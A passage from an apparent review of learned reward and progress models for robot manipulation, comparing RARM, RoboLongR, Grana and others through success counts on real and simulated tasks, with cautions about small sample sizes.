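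On a real arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts and ReWiND in 10 of 40. Each method had only ten attempts at each of the four tasks, so the results for single tasks are uncertain. On the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded seven times (95% interval 40–89%) and ReWiND twice (6–51%), and the intervals overlap. The ReWiND paper reports a twofold advantage over other methods in simulation and a fivefold improvement of pretrained policies on a real two-armed robot.

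Yang and colleagues tested RARM by using it to improve π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the number of successes in 30 test attempts after 90 practice attempts. RoboMeter is a progress model based on a vision-language model.

| Task | Before practice | Reward for success only | RoboMeter's reward | RARM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
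| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM's advantage is largest for folding, where the robot rarely completes the task by chance and so learns almost nothing from a reward for success. The advantage took time to appear, and after 30 practice attempts RARM and RoboMeter both had only four successes at folding. In the task of passing an object between hands, RoboMeter's detailed reward worked much worse than a plain reward for success, so using an unreliable progress estimate can be worse than using no estimate.

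In simulation, Yang and colleagues also pushed the arm off course mid-attempt to test recovery directly. Policies trained with RARM succeeded in 95.6% of undisturbed attempts and 48.2% after a 20-centimetre push, the largest tested. The figures were 48.8% and 23.7% with RoboMeter, and 22.6% and 14.1% with TemporalOT. RARM's policies succeeded most often after every size of push, although the largest cut their success rate by about half.

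Grana's policy tests are smaller. Cao and colleagues used its progress estimates to train policies on recorded attempts in two ways. In offline reinforcement learning, the reward was the change in estimated progress. In weighted cloning, the training loss gave more weight to actions followed by more progress. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. They compare Grana with the next-best reward model for the first two tasks and with ordinary cloning on the same data for the rest.

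| Task | Test attempts per policy | Successes with Grana | Successes in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a star | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Move tubes to a rack | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Assemble an aeroplane, round 1 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Assemble a car, round 1 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Assemble an aeroplane, round 2 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Assemble a car, round 2 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Grana did better in every comparison, but only by two or three attempts. The second round is informative because all the newly collected recordings were successful. Changes in progress could still distinguish the useful actions in them from the useless ones, which a signal for success or failure couldn't have done.

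Cao and colleagues also compared four reward models and found that policies trained with the models that had lower error on the 50 new tasks did as well or better on the star and tube tasks. They suggest using this error to decide which models to test first. It is a better guide than accuracy on successful videos alone because it includes setbacks and recoveries, but four models and two tasks are little evidence for a general rule. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with REMORA, so there is no similar evidence yet that its accuracy leads to better policies.

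Training a policy on recorded attempts is an easier test of a learned reward than letting the policy practise, because the policy has little opportunity to find failures that the reward model scores too highly. In the tests of RARM and RoboLongR, the policy did practise using the learned reward.
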